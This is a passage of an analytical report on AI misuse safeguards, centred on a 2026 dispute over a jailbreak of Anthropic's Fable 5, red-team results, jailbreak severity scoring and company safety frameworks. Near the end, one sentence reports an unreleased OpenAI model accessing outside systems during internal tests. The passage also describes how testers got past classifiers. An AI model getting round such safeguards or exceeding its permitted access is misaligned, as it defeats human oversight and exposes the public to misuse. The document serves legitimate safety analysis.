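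As suggested earlier for unlearning, any engineered inability should therefore count as an inability only if serious attempts to reverse it fail. Testers should train the model on the missing material with at least as much money, skill and data as the attackers named in the claim. They should also give it relevant documents and access to the best other models available, and try these methods together, because training and documents combined defeated every defence in the *Deep Ignorance* study.

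If some of those attackers could afford to restore the ability, the removal is only a safeguard. Existing unlearning methods are safeguards by this standard. Filtering biology data before training is the most promising candidate for a true inability, but the evidence comes from tests of small models against an attack that cost about $150 in computing.

Filtering can still be a useful safeguard when it doesn't make the model fully incapable. If the model is hosted and users can't retrain it, a jailbreaker would have to supply the missing facts in the prompt, where a classifier might spot them. Filtering may therefore fail in different cases from the other layers. Attackers can run a published model without the classifier, so the protection depends on how hard it is to find the missing material and teach the model to use it.

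## The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Four months before Moonshot cut security data from K3.1 Pro's training, Anthropic took the opposite approach when it released a model with the strongest hacking abilities it had ever measured, relying on safeguards to keep the public from using them. Three days later, a US government order led the company to take the model offline after researchers at Amazon reported a way past those safeguards.

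### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

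If the classifiers worked perfectly, a hacker using Fable 5 would get only the help that Opus 4.8 already offered. The danger therefore lay in the difference between the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how large that difference was without safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a memory flaw without hints (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
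| Progress towards a full exploit of a browser component (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Building a working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 was only slightly better at reproducing known flaws but ten times as likely to turn a Firefox crash into a working exploit. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so neither model would do as well against the real program.

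### What the red teams found

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it didn't expect its cybersecurity classifiers to be perfectly robust, but did expect them to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. In the earlier notation, *E* was a few days of expert work.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Some of that work was a public bounty on a different model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort, and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task at the simpler end of the set. A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants couldn't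 automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 330 hours. The change of model adds further uncertainty.

AISI's red team made the most progress towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The team was still working on the method when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a short test in an unfamiliar setting, so the times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

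Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, used Opus 4.8, running with safeguards very similar to Fable's, to exploit a Firefox flaw. It had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt the method. The company found no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could break a task into pieces and backtrack when blocked. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. So Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than its predecessors', but attackers could already get a good deal of hacking help from Opus 4.8. This matters because Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as its baseline.

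### From Amazon's report to the export order

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly took the findings to Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about frontier models in general, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

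Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Fortune (2026), it required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties.

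The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Politico reported that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).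 He could have done so even if the company was willing to work on a fix.

The bypass may not have been the government's only reason. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report, based on one unnamed person, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. The company was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, although Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether security concerns were driving the decision, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The order therefore doesn't reliably show how officials would judge a safeguard claim on technical grounds alone.

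### How strong the guardrails had to be

Sacks argued that because Fable and Mythos are the same model and only the guardrails separate them, the public has Mythos if the guardrails fail. He found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be minor, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

His premise is correct, since Anthropic never claimed that the underlying model was incapable. His conclusion would follow if the jailbreak were universal, but a narrow jailbreak gives an attacker only some of the model's capabilities, and the danger depends on which ones.

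Officials also seem to have wanted different things. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the reported jailbreak. An unnamed official complained more broadly to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Taken literally, that complaint implies that a developer must not release such a model until its guardrails are impossible to bypass. Axios listed making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one way to end the dispute, but added that this may not be achievable.

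Anthropic had made the same point in its statement. It suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance, and it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed instead to make universal jailbreaks require a great deal of resources and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly, which is why it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

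AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, which supports Anthropic's position on perfect resistance. The prediction of a general halt is less certain. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos set. If officials had demanded perfect guardrails only at or above that bar, weaker models could have stayed on sale because of what they couldn't do, while no model as capable as Mythos could have been released to the public. Such a policy would have adopted the harshest view of safeguards, that they deserve no credit.

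The government eventually accepted imperfect safeguards. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to Bove. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, and Anthropic warned publicly that people would find more jailbreaks.

A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). CAISI tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Each account of CAISI's view comes from one side of the dispute. Both could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted a better fix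 for this bypass.

### What the bypass released

Anthropic's main defence depended on how it had designed Fable's classifiers. Many requests about cybersecurity are "dual use", meaning that they could help either a defender or an attacker. After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories that the classifiers try to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
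| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

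Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer a "safety margin", which is different from the margin of safety in a capability test. The buffer for Fable 5 is larger than in any earlier release. An attacker who disguises a request just well enough to pass the classifier may reach only the harmless or low-risk tasks inside the buffer. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts Amazon's finding in that category.

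To support this, Anthropic gave other models the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the one exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. If so, this particular output would have given attackers nothing they couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

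Calling the jailbreak "minor" is still debatable because of the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only the identification of a few simple, known vulnerabilities, and the demonstration appeared in its 30 June account. Exploit development is in the high-risk category that Fable's classifiers are supposed to block. The type of task alone would suggest a more serious failure, so Anthropic's case for calling the jailbreak minor depends on how easy this exploit was.

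Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, largely agreed with Anthropic. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the model was doing ordinary defensive work and that any attempt to stop this would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic had given her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

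Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, though Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the report. According to CyberScoop, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That fits the small gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in reproducing known flaws, but not the results on exploitation, where Mythos 5 got 78% of the way through ExploitBench on average and GPT-5.5 got 34%.

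The comparison with other models did not persuade officials, who maintained, according to Fortune, that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Sacks compared the whole unguarded model with what was already public, and by that measure it would be serious if the guardrails failed, whereas Anthropic compared only what the bypass had exposed.

Anthropic was defending a safeguard claim, but its main evidence was about capability. It conceded that the safeguard had failed here and argued that the failure gave an attacker no meaningful uplift. That argument is an inability claim about one way of using the model, rather than all of them. In the earlier notation, *c(w)* for the bypass had turned out to be low, so Anthropic argued that *u(w)* was low too.

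Under-elicitation can weaken an inability claim of this kind. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. This was a sensible way to check whether the safeguards worked, but a poor way to measure how much an attacker could gain. A serious attacker would use the same bypass to look for flaws that nobody had found. Even if weaker models can match the results in the report, they might not match the best results the bypass could produce.

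A better test would use the bypass on tasks where the two models differ most. On the Firefox exploits, the unguarded model succeeded 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8%. If Fable 5 with the bypass stayed near 8.8%, Anthropic's defence would be strong. If it approached 88.4%, Sacks would be right that the bypass had given Mythos to the public, at least for that kind of attack. Fable's other safeguards might well have stopped the harder tasks. In testing without the bypass, its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns.

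### The cost of the repair

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that when the technique gets through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

That second point matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless monitoring catches them first. The 99% figure also applies only to this technique, not to methods that Anthropic hasn't seen.

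Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that this has happened. Attackers can turn to foreign or open models, she writes, while many defenders will never qualify for Mythos and must use a weaker model whenever Fable's classifiers flag a request.

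The repair shows that Anthropic could block the behaviour, but the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, as she warned. Anthropic has not said how many more, so it is hard to judge whether the repair was worthwhile. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the repair added little direct protection against this technique, while defenders had more of their harmless requests blocked.

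### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute had exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft one. An early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

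| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target it works for | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the method into an attack | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
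| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The first two axes correspond roughly to *u(w)*, the uplift an attacker gets, and the other two to *c(w)*, the effort it takes. Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

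Because the scores are added, a public, easy jailbreak that gives slight help could end up at the same level as a secret one that gives expert help. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 attackers, by contrast, a tiny gain in capability kept the total harm small however many people had the jailbreak. On the scale, capability gain limits the result in this way only when it is zero. Scoring then stops and the result is CJS-0, even if the method is public and works every time.

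Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Under the draft, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would receive a severe rating. If the same jailbreak made a model do the same thing today, it would get a zero for capability gain and a rating of CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

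For Log4Shell, the lower rating makes sense because defenders also know about the flaw. The comparison is less reassuring when the baseline rises because rival models have become better at attacking. A jailbreak that lets a model build new exploits would drop to CJS-0 once another widely available model could build them just as easily, much as a stronger open model can make an old inability claim true again. A low rating is therefore evidence about the effect of one jailbreak, but it is little evidence of how safe people are from AI-assisted attacks.

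The baseline also affects what the classifier should block. Fable 5 is supposed to block searches for flaws that other models can't easily find and allow many searches for flaws they can easily find. But the classifier often has to decide before anyone knows what flaw a search will uncover. As other models improve, Anthropic can move more tasks into the low-risk category without changing Fable 5. If its next model is further ahead of other models, more tasks become high-risk and the company has to block more.

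Anthropic faced the second situation with Fable 5.1, a later version with stronger hacking abilities, and chose a wider safety margin for it. Even so, improved safeguards led to fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. The company reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, whereas for Fable 5 it had reported that no tester had found a universal one. These standards differ because a universal jailbreak that was expensive to use and known only to a trusted tester could score below critical.

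## What can be claimed once a model is capable

An inability claim can justify a release only if it is true, and leading models now have many of the abilities that developers used to say models lacked. This is the main practical objection to relying on inability alone. Anthropic, for example, never claimed that the model behind Fable 5 was unable to help hackers, and such a claim would have been false, given the model's test scores. Clymer and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2024 when they gave capability tests a weak rating for scalability.

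### How developers moved from inability to safeguards

Until 2025, the leading companies mostly defended their releases by saying that the models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows that from October 2024 Anthropic had to make "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from" its danger thresholds or add stronger safeguards.

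Anthropic knew its evidence had gaps. The 2023 version of the policy called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer for growth in model scale. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and that the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. It dropped the 1% and sixfold figures in 2024, partly because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

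In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. The threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. The policy required the stricter protections unless Anthropic could show that the model was below this threshold.

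OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) predicted that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". By June, OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards because its models were approaching its own threshold for biological capability. Within about three months of Anthropic's decision, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

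In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which goes further than saying that a dangerous ability couldn't be ruled out. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. More testing can't justify claiming that such a model lacks this ability, because better elicitation can only raise the measured ability.

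### A review of the new safeguard claims

About three months after Anthropic's decision, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, reviewed what the four companies had published about their safeguards. He had earlier found their claims about what their models could not do poorly supported too. He argued that a company that relies on safeguards has to stop extremists both from getting help through its service and from obtaining the model's weights.

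| Company | Misuse through the company's service | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan based on classifiers, with decent evidence that they are robust, but not a full safety case | Adequate if the company's description is true, but the standard leaves out many insiders |
| OpenAI | Similar, though he thought Anthropic's account was better | The company said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but not which attackers it could stop |
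| Google DeepMind | Used classifiers but published almost nothing about its safeguards | Credible claim to meet level 2 of RAND's five security levels, which he considered too low |
| xAI | Said it had filters, but not what they were or how well they worked | Claimed it could stop motivated attackers other than governments, which he found very implausible |

xAI reported that its model answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even with a jailbreak and no filters. Stein-Perlman replied that the model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have chosen narrow safeguards that worked well on the few topics they covered.

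The dispute over insiders is harder to settle. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its security standard, it changed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Stein-Perlman suspected that the company couldn't meet the old version. He also argued that hackers can often break into an employee's account, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Theft may be the less likely route, but a single thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model.

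Stein-Perlman judged published documents, so a company with good but secret safeguards would have done badly. Still, his assessment of misuse safeguards fits the later results of Timm and colleagues, who found universal jailbreaks on newer models from xAI and Google but not on those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two comparisons of four companies can't show that published evidence predicts robustness, but they suggest that outsiders can tell some stronger safeguard claims from weaker ones.

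### Four options for someone who distrusts safeguards

A developer that doesn't trust safeguards could withhold a capable model, since outsiders can't jailbreak one they can't reach. But hackers could still steal the weights, so withholding the model depends on good security, which is another safeguard. Withholding the model also keeps it from people who would use it to fix software or develop vaccines.

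The benefit of withholding a model depends on what other developers do. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it has some force when rivals are close behind. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, as AISI estimated, withholding one company's model may delay attackers by less than a year. Defenders could still fix many flaws in that time.

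Another option is to keep most attackers from reaching the model by limiting it to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. In plans from 2024, Anthropic said it would judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and whether their intended use was beneficial. It called vetting a "compensating control" for partners who needed its usual safeguards adjusted. In the earlier example with 1,000 attackers, if vetting mistakenly admits 1% of them, the model adds 0.1 successes a year, compared with 0.5 for filters that 5% of attackers get past.

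However, vetting is itself a safeguard. An attacker could forge credentials, bribe an employee or hack an approved organisation, and nobody has tested how much effort determined attackers would put into this. Anyone who rejects classifiers because attackers' full effort is untested should doubt vetting for the same reason. Vetting is arguably harder to defeat, because an attacker can send a classifier thousands of versions of a request but can't easily submit thousands of applications. But this is an argument that *c(w)*, the effort an attacker needs, is high, and a strict believer doesn't accept such arguments.

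The developer could instead weaken the model until an inability claim is true, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data or releasing a smaller model. Of the four options, this best fits the strict view, which trusts only inability claims. The developer still has to establish the claim with thorough elicitation and a margin of safety. Honest users also lose whatever the developer removes. They might hardly notice the loss of some specialised facts about viruses, but a model that is bad at finding software flaws is also worse at ordinary programming.

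Finally, a developer could release a capable model only where people can already get comparable help elsewhere. Even a model that is dangerous in absolute terms may then give attackers almost no uplift, provided they can get past the safeguards on rival models.

This option lets the accepted level of risk rise over time. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time, and each developer may add up to two percentage points compared with the models already on sale. The first release raises the rate to 12% and the second to 14%. After five releases, attackers succeed 20% of the time, twice as often as at the start, even though every developer has followed the rule.

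A fixed baseline would prevent this, because the second release would already be four points above the original 10%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both define some of their danger thresholds against fixed baselines. Anthropic suggests measuring how much its model helps with novel chemical and biological weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI.

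Google DeepMind and OpenAI both consider rival models when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that if other models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic attaches more conditions to this argument. If industry-wide risk is high and the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. These conditions would make a gradual rise in risk easier to see but wouldn't stop it.

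### What current rules ask for

The companies' frameworks and the EU's code of practice accept both inability claims and safeguard claims. They differ in how much testing they require for an inability claim and in how developers must show that safeguards work.

| Rules | Does an inability finding end the inquiry? | Elicitation | Evidence for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Mostly: the protections for each danger apply above a threshold, but Anthropic still has to report on the model's risks | "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | "a strong case that these measures are difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" |
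| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes, unless the model later changes substantially or new evidence appears | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | Tests and threat modelling, with a safety case for models at a critical level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mostly: the requirement for safeguards begins at a threshold | A version that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm" |
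| EU code, July 2025 | Only if the developer leaves a safety margin | Enough to match what realistic misusers could do | Robustness to attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning |

Google DeepMind accepts inability claims most explicitly. It considers a model below all its thresholds to pose "an acceptable level of risk", because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. But it also warns that outsiders "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk". It therefore sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Its framework doesn't specify how large this safety margin must be.

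Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind considers refusal rates and tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which might show that attackers "are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". It can also consider how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and how its defences might fail after release. Clymer and colleagues used some of the same quantities to estimate expected harm. However, Google DeepMind's framework sets no limit for the result of this assessment, and the company judges its own evidence. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

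Anthropic's elicitation rules have become less specific. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% figure from 2023 with a requirement that testers match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. The current policy contains neither. Anthropic abandoned fixed methods because new research makes them outdated, but the 2024 requirement avoided that problem and would still be useful for judging an inability claim.

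The current policy is more detailed about safeguards and separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do regardless of its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's own commitments include keeping at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is a modest minimum, since someone found a universal jailbreak for an early version within a week of its public demo in 2025.

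For models that could help develop novel weapons, the industry recommendation is much stricter. Even well-funded and well-staffed attackers should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" the model. In the earlier notation, Anthropic has raised *E*, the limit on the effort that its safeguard claim covers. By the end of 2025, AISI had broken every system it had tested, so developers may find this standard hard to meet. Anthropic expects to continuously meet its standard for the less demanding weapons threshold, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It therefore accepts one of the main reasons for distrusting safeguards but still gives them some credit.

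Anthropic's policy has no separate misuse threshold for hacking, the ability that led to the June 2026 export controls. The strict wording about jailbreaks therefore doesn't apply directly to the danger that led the government to act against Fable 5. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have thresholds for hacking.

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built adequate safeguards, and to "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". Abilities at the "Critical" level also require safeguards during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, and management makes the final decision. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's plans for safeguards against misuse were heading in a fine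 direction, but that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026 it was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The EU code is the only one of the four that a developer didn't write for itself. It includes a safety margin, so a score just below the dangerous level isn't enough. This addresses the worry that inability claims rest on untested effort. However, the code is voluntary, and companies write their own frameworks to put it into practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, publicly summarizes how the company meets the code and also covers its obligations under California law.

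An older survey, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found elicitation in only seven of the 12 company policies that existed at the time, though all 12 included something on accountability. A developer's policy could therefore make someone responsible for judging an inability claim without requiring anyone to draw out the model's full ability first.

None of the three companies' frameworks states how many hours or dollars of attack a safeguard must withstand. The terms "strong case" and "sufficiently minimize" let each company decide this for itself, usually after it has built the model and has a commercial reason to release it.

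### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", and that the classifiers were not yet "at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. On the same day, Lotz (2026) reported a separate delay to training in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

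A classifier that is good enough for one model can be too weak for a more capable one, even if it works just as well. In the example with 1,000 attackers, the developer could tolerate up to 10% of them getting past the safeguards. If a more capable model raised each attacker's chance of success by five percentage points instead of one, that limit would fall to 2%.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude judges each conversation for signs of misuse just after it responds. Since June, the check had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. These percentages don't count misuse that both systems missed.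 Because the check comes after the model has answered, it is most useful against attackers who need many answers.

The pause resembles a strict believer's first option, which is to withhold the model. But a strict believer would withhold a dangerous model however good its classifiers became, while Anthropic intends to resume releases once the classifiers improve. Its decision fits the view that developers can measure safeguards well enough to decide whether to release a model. Amodei (2026) likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse in cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on which safeguards developers choose and how well they test them.

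The decision also makes Anthropic's safeguard claims somewhat more credible, because a company that has delayed launches over weak classifiers is harder to accuse of approving whatever it builds. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when its classifiers have met it. Outsiders could judge the decision better if the company published how much attacker effort the classifiers had to withstand and test results from before and after the improvements.

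Anthropic may now have a better way to produce such results. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. The company compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. This partly answers the objection that users will always put in more effort than testers, since an automated system can keep working for as long as the company pays for computing. However, bounty hunters may be less capable than a hostile government's team, and the comparison covered biological weapons rather than hacking.
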